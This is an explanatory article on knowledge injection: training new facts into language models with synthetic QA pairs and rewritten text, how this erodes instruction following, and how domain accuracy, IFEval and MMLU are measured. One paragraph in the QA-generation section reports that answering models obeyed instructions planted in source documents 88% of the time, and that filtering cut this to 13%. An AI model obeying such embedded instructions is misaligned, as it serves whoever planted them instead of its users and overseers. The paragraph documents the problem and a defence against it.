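# Synthetic training data for adding knowledge to language models: domain accuracy against instruction following

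## What it means to train new facts into a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Everything it learns in training, including facts, is stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights stay fixed once training ends, so they contain nothing about later events or about documents that were not in the training data, such as a company's internal handbook. Knowledge injection is further training that stores new facts in the weights, so that the model can answer questions about them without the source in its input.

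When the source is a small document collection, developers usually have a language model restate it as question-and-answer pairs, single facts or rewritten passages, then train the target model on the restatements. This usually raises domain accuracy, which is the share of held-out questions (ones not used in training) about the documents that the model answers correctly without being given the documents. It often also makes the model worse at following instructions.

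### The stages of training

Developers build a chat assistant in stages, starting with pretraining, which uses by far the most text. The model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code, and in doing so acquires language, general knowledge and some reasoning. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for one openly released model family. Its developers pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained them on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and then on long documents for another 50 or 100 billion tokens.

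A model at this point is a base model, trained only to predict text. When given a question, it may continue with the answer or with more questions, since both are plausible text. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2025) describes base models as text-completion models whose training objective does not match the goal of following instructions. The distinction between base and instruction-tuned models is less clear than it used to be, because developers now mix some instruction data into the late stages of base training, as Ettinger and colleagues did.

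Instruction tuning turns the base model into an instruct model, which follows instructions and holds a conversation. It normally begins with supervised fine-tuning, which is training on prompts with target answers. Olmo 3's developers added preference tuning, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning, in which a scoring procedure grades the model's own answers. These stages use far less text than pretraining and mostly shape how the model responds.

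Continued pretraining means more next-token training on plain text after the original pretraining. Developers have long used it to specialise models in fields such as medicine and law. *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) lists projects of this kind that used between about 15 billion and 620 billion tokens. The paper's own collection of 265 articles and short books held 1.3 million tokens, about ten thousand times fewer than the smallest of those projects used.

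### The two losses

Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the text in front of it. In continued pretraining every token counts. For a document of $N$ tokens, the loss is

$$L_{\text{doc}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P_\theta(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}).$$

Here $w_i$ is the token at position $i$, $w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}$ are the tokens before it, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $P_\theta$ is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. The sum runs over the whole document, and dividing by $N$ makes it an average. Since $\ln$ is the natural logarithm, a token assigned probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, one assigned 0.5 adds about 0.7, and one assigned 0.01 adds about 4.6.

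Supervised fine-tuning usually counts only the answer. For a question $q$ and an answer of $M$ tokens, $a_1$ to $a_M$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{ans}} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ln P_\theta(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}).$$

The question still affects training because the model uses it to predict each answer token $a_i$, but the loss does not include predictions of the question's own tokens.

Computing the loss only on answer tokens is conventional, but not obviously best. Chatterjee and colleagues varied the weight on prompt and answer tokens across five models and three instruction datasets. Answer-only loss had the best average score in none of the fifteen combinations of model and dataset, and equal weight on all tokens was best in one. However, they studied general instruction tuning, so their result doesn't show which weighting is best for teaching a model facts.

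The choice of loss is also separate from the kind of text. In *Inject, Align, Recover*, Kou, Shi and colleagues (2026) put a short reading instruction in the prompt and an entire document in the answer position, so the answer-only loss covers every token of the document.

### One document in three forms

Suppose a company has this short notice on file:

> Tellwick Pumps opened a returns desk in Leith in March 2025. It accepts unopened pumps for 45 days after delivery. Refunds above £500 need the signature of the desk's manager, Ruth Dalgleish.

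The table shows what a model might write from it. Bold marks the tokens on which the loss is usually computed for each form.

| Form | Training text |
|---|---|
| QA pair (supervised fine-tuning) | How many days does a Tellwick Pumps customer have to return an unopened pump? **45 days after delivery.** |
| Fact statement, in two wordings (continued pretraining) | **Ruth Dalgleish must sign any Tellwick Pumps refund above £500.** / **A Tellwick Pumps refund of more than £500 needs Ruth Dalgleish's signature.** |
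| Rewritten passage (continued pretraining) | **Customers of Tellwick Pumps can send an unopened pump back to the Leith returns desk, which opened in March 2025, within 45 days of delivery. If the refund comes to more than £500, the desk's manager, Ruth Dalgleish, has to sign for it.** |

The QA pair has the same form as the questions the model will face later, but its loss covers only a few tokens and one fact, so it doesn't teach the model who signs for refunds. Kou and colleagues point out that in QA data generally, facts left out of the generated questions contribute nothing to the loss. In the original notice, the sentence about refunds doesn't mention Tellwick Pumps, so a model has to carry the company's name over from two sentences earlier. The fact statements fix this because each one makes sense alone. The rewritten passage keeps all the facts and the links between them, but much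 of its loss falls on ordinary connecting words.

A developer can also use answer-only loss to train on fact statements and passages by placing a prompt before them. The developer then computes the loss only on the text after the prompt.

### Why the documents alone teach so little

A model can learn to reproduce a text almost perfectly and still fail to answer questions about it, so training on the notice as it stands, though simpler, may not be enough. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, trained Llama-2 7B on Wikipedia articles about films from 2023 until its perplexity on them fell to one. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a value of one means the model predicted practically every token with certainty. Its accuracy on questions about the articles rose from 9.5% to only 27.6%, and instruction tuning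 afterwards brought it to 30.3%. The original model scored 72.2% when it had the right article in the prompt.

Yang and colleagues had a worse result when they trained Llama 3 8B on the raw text of their articles and books, which totaled 1.3 million tokens. Its accuracy on four-choice questions about the texts fell below the 39.49% it had scored before training. They suggest that heavy training on a narrow collection may have damaged the model's general English, and that each fact appeared in too few forms. They then had GPT-4 write 455 million tokens about the same texts, roughly 350 for every original token, mostly by discussing how pairs and triples of people, places and ideas in each text relate to one another. Training on this synthetic corpus raised accuracy to 56.22%.

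Part of the explanation is how often the model sees a fact. *Facts in Stats* summarises a 2024 experiment in which researchers inserted fictional facts during pretraining. Each exposure to a fact slightly raised its probability, but the gain faded unless the fact was repeated. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), models with 360 million parameters (weights) improved quickly in accuracy on invented facts over roughly the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. Those models were small and still in pretraining, so the counts may not apply to a larger model that already knows a great deal.

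Repeating the original documents hundreds of times is not a good way to supply the exposure. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) trained three instruct models on about 9,000 updated Wikipedia pages and tested them after every epoch (a full pass through the data). The loss fell steadily, but the models learned facts in one epoch and lost them in another, and they barely learned about rarely mentioned people and places. When a 1-billion-parameter Llama was trained for 100 epochs on 100 pages, recall peaked between the third and fifth epochs and then collapsed. Jiang and colleagues had found that more epochs helped, so the two studies disagree about how much repetition helps. Mousavi and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen, and this may account for some of the difference.

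The cleanest evidence that varied wording helps models use new facts comes from *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026). The researchers taught Qwen3 models invented facts, for example that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. Some models trained on the same statement repeated in two fixed formats, others on 24 varied examples. The models trained on repetition could recite the fact but often could not use it, say to work out that a Zorvathine vessel would melt if filled with liquid nitrogen. For these models, the share of answers that mentioned the right fact exceeded the share that answered the question by 26 to 28 percentage points. With varied examples the gap was 3 to 4 points. More repetition gave no consistent improvement on the harder questions, but training on 24 differently worded prompts that asked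 only for the fact itself closed most of the gap.

The restating model adds variety that a small collection of texts lacks, and it need not be stronger than the model being trained. In *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025) worked with 117 news articles and found that Llama-2 7B learned about as much from its own paraphrases as from those of GPT-4o, a far more capable model.

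### Forgetting

Good instruction following depends on the weights that instruction tuning produced. Training on new documents changes those same weights, so an update that helps the model learn new facts can also make it worse at following instructions. A decline in an earlier ability caused by later training is called forgetting. Both losses above are computed only on the new text, so neither measures whether the model has started to ignore word limits or answer in the wrong format.

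Training new facts into a model can greatly reduce its ability to follow instructions. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a research post from an AI company, describes training the instruct model Qwen3-8B on the company's internal documents. Accuracy on questions about the company rose from 18% to 43%, but the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, fell from 85% to 45%. The problem also occurs with QA data, even though it looks like conversation. Kou and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on QA pairs with answer-only loss, and domain accuracy rose from 11.2% to 35.5% while IFEval fell from 77.1% to 54.2%.

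A model that can no longer answer questions about a fact may still retain some of what it learned. O'Neill and colleagues trained twenty facts into a model one at a time. When they trained by repetition, the model then answered only 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly, compared with 46% when they used varied examples. Yet for facts on which the repetition-trained model now failed every question, a median of 69% of the original rise in the statement's log-probability remained. Lost instruction following may behave differently from lost facts, but this result is a reason to measure a model's behavior separately from what its weights still hold.

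### Retrieval as the alternative

The standard alternative is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds relevant passages and places them in the prompt. It is hard to beat on accuracy. In the experiments of Mousavi and colleagues, it did as well as the best trained models or better. In those of Yang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B scored 60.35% with retrieval alone and 56.22% with training alone. But the search can miss the right passage, and Abonizio and colleagues saw accuracy drop sharply when they retrieved short chunks instead of whole articles. Kou and colleagues add that retrieval may be unavailable, too slow, or undesirable for privacy. Privacy is mostly a reason to run a small model on an organisation's own machines, which could run a search system as well. Training and retrieval can also be combined, and Yang and colleagues got their best result, 62.60%, by giving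 retrieved passages to the model they had trained.

### Three choices

Training facts into a model requires choosing the form of the data, the training stage at which to use it, and the model itself. The form determines which facts contribute to the training loss and in how many wordings, as the Tellwick notice shows.

Developers can add new facts to a model before or after instruction tuning. Yang and colleagues trained a base model on their synthetic text and then tuned it to follow instructions, so the model had no instruction-following behaviour for the new facts to damage. With this order, the developer must do the instruction tuning, and the makers of the best assistants keep the data and scoring models they use for it private. Thinking Machines and Kou and colleagues started from finished instruct models, which is cheaper but risks damaging the model's existing behaviour.

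The same training data can affect models very differently. Kou and colleagues trained four small instruct models on the same QA data. Llama-3.2-3B gained 24.3 points of domain accuracy and lost 22.9 on IFEval. SmolLM3-3B, which is about the same size, gained 16.8 and lost 41.5.

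## How domain accuracy and instruction following are measured

Researchers measure what a model has learned by asking it questions about the new documents. To find out what it has lost, they use general tests such as IFEval, which measures instruction following. Scores on both kinds of test depend on details that vary between papers, such as how closely the questions resemble the training data and whether a program or another model marks the answers.

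### Closed-book questions

In a closed-book test, the model receives only the question. Kou and colleagues generated QA pairs from two document collections and held out 750 pairs from one and 575 from the other. A held-out question can cover a fact that a training question covered in other words or a fact that no training question mentioned, and the accuracy figure combines both cases.

The score also needs a baseline, because the model may already know the answers. Qwen3-4B answered 70.6% of the questions on Kou and colleagues' Chinese collection before any training, so a high score after training mostly reflects what the model already knew. Small differences between scores are also weak evidence. At 35% accuracy on 750 questions, sampling error alone gives a 95% margin of about 3.4 points either way. Kou and colleagues trained each model only once, so variation between training runs adds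 to this uncertainty.

### From recall to inference

The easiest test question is the exact one used in training, which a model can answer by reciting. *Data Doping or True Intelligence?* (Jan, Ali and colleagues, 2025) compared two harder kinds of question. The researchers trained five models on one QA pair for each of 126 facts about events of 2024. They then asked about each fact in new words that shared only essential names with the training question. They also asked one broader question per fact, selected from those written by crowd workers, that a model could answer only by applying the fact. Llama-3.2-3B correctly answered 61% of the reworded questions and 30% of the broader ones. All five models scored less than half as well on the broader questions as on the reworded ones.

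A broader question may need several facts at once, or some reasoning from them. Hou, An and colleagues (2026) test single-fact, multi-fact and inference questions separately in *From Memorization to Absorption*. Their BLANK benchmark contains 776 documents on subjects that Qwen3-4B knew almost nothing about. One document describes Aurelius Vance, a Canadian marine biologist born in 1962 who became director of an institute in 2008. The single-fact question asks for his nationality, the multi-fact question asks for his nationality and profession, and the inference question asks how old he was when he became director.

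Multi-fact questions are harder even for a model that has no special trouble combining facts, because every part has to be right. With the strongest supervised method that Hou and colleagues tested, the model correctly answered 54.54% of BLANK's single-fact questions and 11.43% of its multi-fact questions, which have two to four parts. If the model recalled each fact independently at that single-fact rate, it would get about 30% of two-part questions and 9% of four-part questions fully right. Hou and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the model can retrieve facts only in the form it was trained on, but ordinary gaps in recall could explain most of it.

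The same model scored 7.10% on inference questions. In an open-book control, the original Qwen3-4B had the source page in its prompt and still answered only 36.61% of these questions, so a small model's reasoning limits its score even when it has the facts. A larger Gemini model with the documents answered 95.24%, which shows that the questions are answerable. Without the documents, it answered 34.43%, so researchers would have to filter BLANK again before using it on a model that knows more than Qwen3-4B.

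Hou and colleagues' second benchmark, COUNTER, tests whether a new fact replaces an old one. They had Qwen3-4B write encyclopedia pages from memory, then had a Gemini model change the names, dates and numbers on each page. One rewritten page credits the video game *Resident Evil Village* to a studio called Aetheris instead of Capcom. Plain accuracy doesn't show whether a wrong answer is the old fact or a new invention, so Hou and colleagues sample five answers to each single-fact question and count a failure if the old fact appears in any of them. The strongest supervised method failed on 38.14% of questions. The old fact may have appeared in far fewer of the individual answers, perhaps as few as 9%, since $1 - 0.91^5 \approx 0.38$.

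KGFACT, a test from *MIXSD* (2026), measures both whether a model has learned new facts and whether it can still use facts given in its prompt. It uses facts about invented people, places and organisations, with one training question per fact. The researchers first test recall of the trained facts closed-book, without the facts in the prompt. They then repeat the questions open-book, with the relevant facts in the prompt among 50 others about the same entities. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B answered 97.3% of the open-book questions on the larger version of KGFACT. After supervised fine-tuning, it recalled 99.6% of the facts closed-book but answered none of the open-book questions, a failure that the closed-book score alone would have missed. Larger models lost less of this ability, and Qwen3-8B still answered 71.4% of the open-book questions after training.

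### IFEval

IFEval (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) has about 500 prompts containing demands such as "write at least 300 words" or "do not use any commas". Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all demands that the model meets. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts in which it meets every demand. If two prompts each contain both of the demands above, and a model misses only the length demand in one of them, it scores 75% at the instruction level and 50% at the prompt level.

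Each IFEval score has a strict version, which checks the answer as written, and a loose version, which ignores extras such as an introductory line. Kou and colleagues report the strict instruction-level score. IFEval scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same version.

A model can meet some demands by accident. The answer "45 days after delivery" has no commas and stays within almost any word limit, so training on short answers can help a model meet some demands while making it fail others, such as a minimum length. Kou and colleagues also trained base models on raw documents and then on QA pairs, without general instruction tuning, and these models still scored between 24.1% and 31.8%. Some of that may come from instruction data in their original pretraining, but a score of 25% probably still means that little instruction following is left.

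IFEval scores answers with a program, which can count words but can't tell whether an answer is true, polite or useful, so it misses changes in tone. Its prompts are single requests, so a model could score well and still forget a rule the user set twenty messages earlier. IFEval also doesn't test what a model does when the developer's instructions conflict with the user's.

### How reliable model judges are

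A correct answer about a document can be worded in many ways, so researchers usually use a language model to grade answers. Kou and colleagues had two judge models score each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. When the scores differed, they added a third judge's score and took the median. Across 242,255 answers, the first two judges gave the same score on 70.7%. About half of the disagreements were between 0.5 and 1. Kou and colleagues count both scores as correct when they calculate domain accuracy, and the judges agreed on whether an answer was correct in 84.8% of cases.

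Two judges would sometimes agree by luck, so Kou and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The yes-or-no kappa was .691, which implies that the judges would have agreed on about 51% of answers by chance.

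The choice of judge matters more when only full marks count than when half marks are enough. gpt-oss-120b gave full marks to 32.1% of the answers it graded, and DeepSeek-V3.2 to 12.7%, but they gave at least half marks to similar shares, 45.4% and 46.5% respectively. The two judges graded somewhat different sets of answers, so the comparison is rough.

Two judges can agree and both be wrong, and Kou and colleagues had no human labels to check theirs against. Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026) made this check in *DKL*, a paper on merging new knowledge into instruct models, by comparing Llama-3.3-70B's verdicts with domain experts' labels on answers from Mistral-7B-Instruct. The judge matched the experts on 84% of 76 closed-book answers and 97% of 35 answers that Mistral gave with retrieved documents in its prompt. The experts also agreed less with one another on the closed-book answers,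 which were longer and often contained invented details. They rejected 24 of the 100 closed-book test items because the question or reference answer was vague or incomplete. Jan and colleagues used short, self-contained facts, and their judge was 94% accurate against human labels.

Errors like these can make a gain look smaller than it is. On closed-book answers, Bhushan and colleagues' judge rejected 8 of the 33 that the experts accepted, and accepted 4 of the 43 that they rejected. If those rates held generally, a model with true accuracy $a$ would receive a measured accuracy of about

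$$0.76a + 0.09(1-a) = 0.09 + 0.67a.$$

A true gain of 30 points would then appear as a gain of 20. The judge would still rank two models correctly if it made errors at the same rates on both. The error rates may differ, though, when training has made one model's answers much shorter. Bhushan and colleagues checked the judge only on answers from a model they had not yet trained.

### MMLU scores below chance

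MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to chemistry, with four options per question. A model that had forgotten everything but still picked a letter would score about 25%. After QA training on Kou and colleagues' first collection, Common Corpus, Llama-3.2-3B scored 11.2% and Qwen3-4B scored 8.8%. The lowest score in their experiments was 3.7%. Many answers probably contained no letter that the marking program could read, since a model would need to know the right letter to avoid it systematically.

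The score is the share of answers with a readable letter multiplied by the accuracy of those answers. If Llama's readable answers were at least as accurate as guessing, at most 45% of its answers were readable. If their accuracy matched the original model's overall score of 50.8%, only 22% were readable.

Kou and colleagues told the models to give only the letter of their chosen option and cut off every answer after 10 tokens, but the answers in their training data were natural paragraphs. A model that has learned to write paragraphs may reach the limit before it gives a letter. Kou and colleagues don't report how many answers were unreadable, so we can't tell from the scores how much knowledge the models lost.

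Two results in *MIXSD* show that models can score this low because of the form of their answers. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 0.3% on MMLU before any new training, so forgetting can't explain that score. Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.4% after fine-tuning on KGFACT. About 51% of its wrong answers contained an irrelevant invented name from the training data, another 48% were short stock answers with no reasoning, and only 0.4% were coherent attempts that reached the wrong answer. The marking program had found a final answer in nearly all the wrong answers, so a longer output limit would not have helped.

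Failing to answer in the required form is mainly a loss of instruction following, though it is still a problem for anyone whose software expects a letter. A researcher who treats the MMLU score as a measure of knowledge will therefore overstate how much the model forgot. Reporting the share of unreadable answers would help. Researchers can also compare the probabilities the model assigns to the four letters, which doesn't require it to write an answer.

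### Plotting gains against losses

A plot with domain accuracy on the horizontal axis and general ability on the vertical axis shows both effects of training. Each model is a point, and an arrow can connect the original model to the trained one. An arrow pointing right and down means the model learned new facts but lost general ability. A model is better than another on both measures if its point is further right and higher. If one point is further right and the other is higher, the better choice depends on what the developer needs.

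Kou and colleagues plot the mean of three test scores on the vertical axis. The tests are IFEval, MMLU and MSBench, which is a set of 200 conversational examples judged by models. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B on Common Corpus, before training and after 3 or 17 passes through the same QA data.

| Qwen3-4B | Domain accuracy | IFEval | MMLU | MSBench | Mean of the three general tests |
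|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.3 | 84.8 | 65.8 | 77.0 | 75.9 |
| 3 passes | 42.4 | 51.1 | 8.8 | 51.0 | 37.0 |
| 17 passes | 46.8 | 49.4 | 31.8 | 45.0 | 42.1 |

With the mean on the vertical axis, the 17-pass model looks better than the 3-pass model on both measures. The mean improves only because of MMLU, which rose from far below chance to slightly above it, perhaps because the model gave a readable answer letter more often. IFEval and MSBench both fell, but random variation could explain such small drops. With IFEval on the vertical axis, the 17-pass model is further right but slightly lower. Plotting each general test separately avoids this problem.

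*MIXSD* plots successive checkpoints from the same training run, which shows whether stopping earlier would have preserved more general ability. But the horizontal axis is accuracy on the trained facts, so a model can score higher by memorising them. Points from different studies can be compared on one plot only if the studies used the same questions and marked the answers in the same way.

### Forgetting question by question

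Even on a single test, a model that answers 60% of questions correctly before and after training may have lost some correct answers and gained as many others. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compares each answer before and after training. It defines forgetting, $F$, as the share of all questions whose answers went from right to wrong, and backward transfer, $B$, as the share whose answers went from wrong to right. The change in accuracy is $B - F$, so accuracy stays the same if forgetting and backward transfer are both 15%.

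Some of these changes come from lucky guesses. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among $k$ options, and that its guesses before and after training are independent. The forgetting expected from luck alone is then

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-\bar a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar a_{\text{post}}),$$

where $\bar a_{\text{pre}}$ and $\bar a_{\text{post}}$ are accuracy before and after training. The fraction estimates how many questions the model first got right by guessing, and the second factor is the share it got wrong afterwards. With four options and 60% accuracy both times, luck accounts for 5.3 points. That leaves 9.7 of the 15 points as forgetting.

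Harmon and colleagues applied the method to nearly 30 combinations of model and training. Instruction tuning generally caused low to moderate forgetting, with more on questions about culture and general knowledge, while many mathematics answers went from wrong to right. In an average over all subjects, the gains in mathematics would cancel losses elsewhere.

The correction for guessing doesn't account for answers in the wrong format, because an unreadable answer isn't a guess among four letters. Harmon and colleagues found such failures by reading individual answers. Some models trained on code put their answers inside Python programs, and others replied with a number from the options when the test required a letter.

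## Question-and-answer pairs as training data

Most of the work in training on QA pairs is producing them. The language model that writes the pairs, called the generator, determines which facts the trained model can learn.

### Splitting the documents

Developers first extract the text and cut it into chunks that fit in a prompt. *Easy Dataset* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool that does this for Word files, PDFs and plain text. For complicated PDFs, a model that can read images transcribes the figures. The tool splits the text at line breaks, divides long pieces further and merges short neighbouring ones. Users can then move the boundaries by hand.

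A bad split can separate a fact from the words that identify it. If a chunk began at the second sentence of the Tellwick notice, the generator would have to guess what "it" refers to in the statement that "it" accepts unopened pumps for 45 days.

The generator can also write questions about leftover formatting code instead of the document's content. In *Self-Study Reconsidered*, Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) scattered copies of a meaningless HTML-like fragment through three document collections, then had six models write questions about the text. On average, 53% to 85% of the questions were about the fragment, depending on the collection. A single stray tag would do less harm, but headers and menus often recur on every page of a scraped website.

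### Choosing what to ask about

The simplest prompt supplies a chunk of text and asks for questions, so the generator chooses which facts to cover. Alimaskina and colleagues traced generated questions and other requests back to the passages that supported their answers. They generated 65,000 requests for a collection of patient records and another 65,000 for a collection of research papers, yet 14% to 25% of the text never supported an answer. Some of that text was probably not worth asking about. But early requests accounted for most of the coverage, and later ones kept drawing on the same passages, even when the researchers varied the prompt style.

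Layout also affected which passages the questions drew on. When the researchers used a banner to label an unremarkable paragraph as the most important passage, the share of questions based on that paragraph rose from 25.2% to 36.3%.

A developer can avoid much of this by choosing the target text before asking for a question. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (*Synthetic Knowledge Ingestion*, 2024) generate one question for each sentence, each pair of consecutive sentences and each run of three, with the whole paragraph in the prompt as context. A ten-sentence paragraph gives 10 + 9 + 8 = 27 questions. When Alimaskina and colleagues assigned each question a target sentence, the share of questions about the HTML-like fragment fell from 85% to 53% on one collection and to about 17% on the other two. Single-sentence targets miss facts that depend on several sentences, which is a reason to include the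 longer spans.

Another option is to list the facts first and write questions about each one. *Injecting New Knowledge into Large Language Models via Supervised Fine-Tuning* compared this method with generating more text for teaching GPT-4 about recent sporting events. Generating more text improved accuracy but did not guarantee even coverage of the new facts, and working fact by fact was more systematic.

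### Writing the questions and answers

Each question has to make sense without the document. The answer to "How long do customers have to return a pump?" depends on the shop, so a model trained on one shop's answer could learn to say 45 days for all of them. Bhushan and colleagues therefore instructed the generator not to use pronouns or phrases such as "according to the document", and to name the topic where necessary. Vague questions are still common in generated data. For example, they removed a test question about the state of "the second volume to be mapped to the hostcluster" that didn't identify the procedure.

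The generator then answers each question with the source chunk in its prompt, so that it can copy the facts instead of relying on memory. This works only if the chunk contains the answer. Alimaskina and colleagues found no reliable support in the source for 13.3% of the requests that Qwen3-4B wrote about one collection. The much larger Qwen3-32B did little better, at 11.8%. On the research papers, the rate was 1% or less for both models.

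A faithful answer also repeats any mistake in the source. Zhang and colleagues illustrate their method with a passage on American health savings accounts, which gives a 2024 limit of $4,150 for one person. In the passage, people aged 55 or over can add $1,000 for a total of $4,850, but the correct total is $5,150. One of their sample questions is about the 2023 limit, but the passage mentions only that limits rose by about 7%, so the generator would have to estimate the answer.

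Documents can also contain text that looks like an instruction, such as a template for refusing a request. Alimaskina and colleagues planted 17 kinds of instruction in their documents and found that the answering models obeyed them 88% of the time on average. Deleting passages that matched a list of suspicious words and patterns reduced the rate to 13% and removed almost none of the legitimate text.

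Miao and colleagues vary the pairs by having the generator write for different audiences and in different genres, such as a news summary for executives or a policy discussion for tax specialists. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 pairs from five recent financial reports and tested it on 100 questions. Its score rose from 3.2 to 57.0 with ordinary pairs and to 59.6 with the varied ones, but 100 questions are too few to establish that the variety helped. The average score on five general tests fell by less than two points in both cases, though none of those tests was designed to measure instruction following.

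### Filtering, duplicates and the test set

A model given a second prompt can review each pair against its source. Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, generated 31,777 pairs from German statutes and used a reviewer based on GPT-4 to reject vague, unsupported or redundant ones, which left 23,905. The reviewer rejected 17% of the simplest questions and 37% of those that applied a law to an invented scenario, but none of the 441 that combined several sections of law. The review prompt has room for only one clause, so it is poorly suited to checking questions about several, and their perfect pass rate is weak evidence of their quality.

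Removing duplicates without losing useful rewordings is difficult. Varied wording helps a model use a fact, while exact repetition adds much less. The reviewer in Bashir and colleagues' pipeline rejects any pair "substantially similar" to another from the same clause, a rule that can discard useful rewordings along with the copies.

The last step is to hold out a test set, and how a developer splits the data determines what the test measures. Kou and colleagues held out individual pairs, so their test covers the documents the model trained on. Bashir and colleagues held out whole sections of law, so all the questions about a section are on the same side of the split. This prevents a model from scoring well by memorising near-copies of the test questions. But the test then doesn't measure whether the model learned the facts in the training sections, which is the aim of knowledge injection.

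### What answer-only loss teaches

Suppose the question in a pair is "Who must sign a Tellwick Pumps refund above £500?" and the answer is "Ruth Dalgleish". Training with answer-only loss raises the probability the model assigns to that name after that question. It doesn't train the model to produce "£500" when someone asks which refunds Ruth Dalgleish has to sign. Language models trained on a fact in one direction often fail to recall it in the other, a weakness known as the reversal curse. A developer who wants the model to recall the amount should therefore add a pair with the amount in the answer.

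Facts that appear in no pair are worse off. Training adjusts the weights using the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which each weight should change. For a set $D$ of pairs, the gradient is proportional to

$$\sum_{(q,a)\in D} \nabla_\theta L_{\text{ans}}(q,a).$$

If no question or answer in $D$ includes the fact that the returns desk is in Leith, no term in the sum trains the model on it.

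In an experiment by Bhushan and colleagues, QA pairs helped mainly with the chapters they covered. The researchers trained one model on the text of a five-chapter technical manual and another on the same text plus QA pairs from the first three chapters, then merged each into an instruct model. Adding the pairs raised closed-book accuracy by 26.4 points on questions about the first three chapters and by 2.7 points on questions about the other two. The training loss covered the questions as well as the answers.

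Developers can check how much of the source material their synthetic data covers before they train on it. *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025) had GPT-4o answer test questions with the full document in its prompt, then with only the facts that a generator had extracted from it. Accuracy fell from 99% to 97.1% on one dataset and from 98.4% to 95.5% on another, so the extracted facts contained nearly all the information needed to answer the questions. The same check would work with QA pairs. *AFCS* (2026) uses a judge model to look for each source fact in the synthetic text, and the model's decisions matched human judgments in 96 of 100 reviewed cases. Both checks show whether a fact is present, but not whether some facts have far more questions than others.

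### Questions compared with articles

Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, ran the broadest comparison of QA pairs with other formats. They began with the contrast between fine-tuning's success at changing a model's style and its poor reputation for teaching facts. In one experiment, they trained Gemini 1.5 Pro to reply in ten different tones, such as sarcastic or formal, using 500 to 700 example conversations for each tone. Another model then matched the replies to the tones with 96.3% accuracy. In a second experiment, they trained the same model for 40 epochs on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sports events in 2024 that took place after its training data ended. It answered only 11% of questions about the articles correctly.

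The two experiments differ in more than whether they taught style or facts. The tone data taught one simple thing through conversations, and the test was another conversation. The Wikipedia data contained hundreds of facts, many of them numbers, in articles that looked nothing like the test questions. Zhao and colleagues varied these factors separately. They trained nearly 700 Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash models with LoRA and gave each one six tests, including direct questions, articles with gaps to fill and reasoning problems.

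The researchers invented most of the facts, writing them in pairs that could not both be true. A fictional referee, for example, had shown either 317 or 305 yellow cards in his career. They picked one fact from each pair at random, so a model could not work out the answer from general knowledge. They also kept only test questions that a model could answer when the facts were in its prompt.

In the main comparison, each model learned 20 facts from about 200,000 characters of training text in one of five formats.

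| Format | What the training answer contains | Approximate number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| QA pairs | A direct answer, such as the number of authors a writer has named as influences | 777 |
| Role-play | A direct answer in character, such as a lecturer giving the size of his own class | 677 |
| Longer conversation | A direct answer after an earlier exchange on the same subject | 430 |
| Reasoning | A worked solution that uses the fact along the way | 340 |
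| Wikipedia-style article | A passage that mentions the fact among many others | 100 |

QA pairs gave the best or nearly the best results on every test except reasoning. Articles gave relatively low accuracy on all of them, especially on direct questions. Models usually do better when the test resembles the training data, which would explain why QA pairs did well on questions, but not why they also beat articles at filling gaps in articles. Lack of variety or content is not an obvious explanation either, because the article data contained several rewritten versions and had roughly the same density of information as the QA data.

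Zhao and colleagues suggest that a fact's position in the training text matters. For example, one training article about a shrub gives its altitude range and the local rainfall and temperature before the number of valleys where it grows. The model learns to predict that number after a long passage about the plant, but a test question doesn't include that passage. A QA pair trains the model to produce the number from a short question alone. This is a hypothesis, since the study didn't test the mechanism directly.

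Numbers were harder to learn than facts about categories, such as which fossils occur together, especially after training on articles. The wrong answers were usually the right order of magnitude but not close. For a campaign with 578 donors, one model's answer was 912. Developers who need exact prices, dates or limits should test those separately, because an average over all facts could hide these errors.

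Accuracy on reasoning tests was relatively low whichever format the researchers used. Training on reasoning examples gave the best results on these tests, but the resulting models did worse on direct questions than models trained on QA pairs. In one training example, the user asks how many members of parliament a diplomat might plan to meet, and the answer mentions partway through that a named diplomat met 107. This teaches the number poorly because the question doesn't ask for it. Models that could state a fact when asked often failed to use it in a longer chain of reasoning. Jan and colleagues saw a similar gap between their reworded and broader questions.

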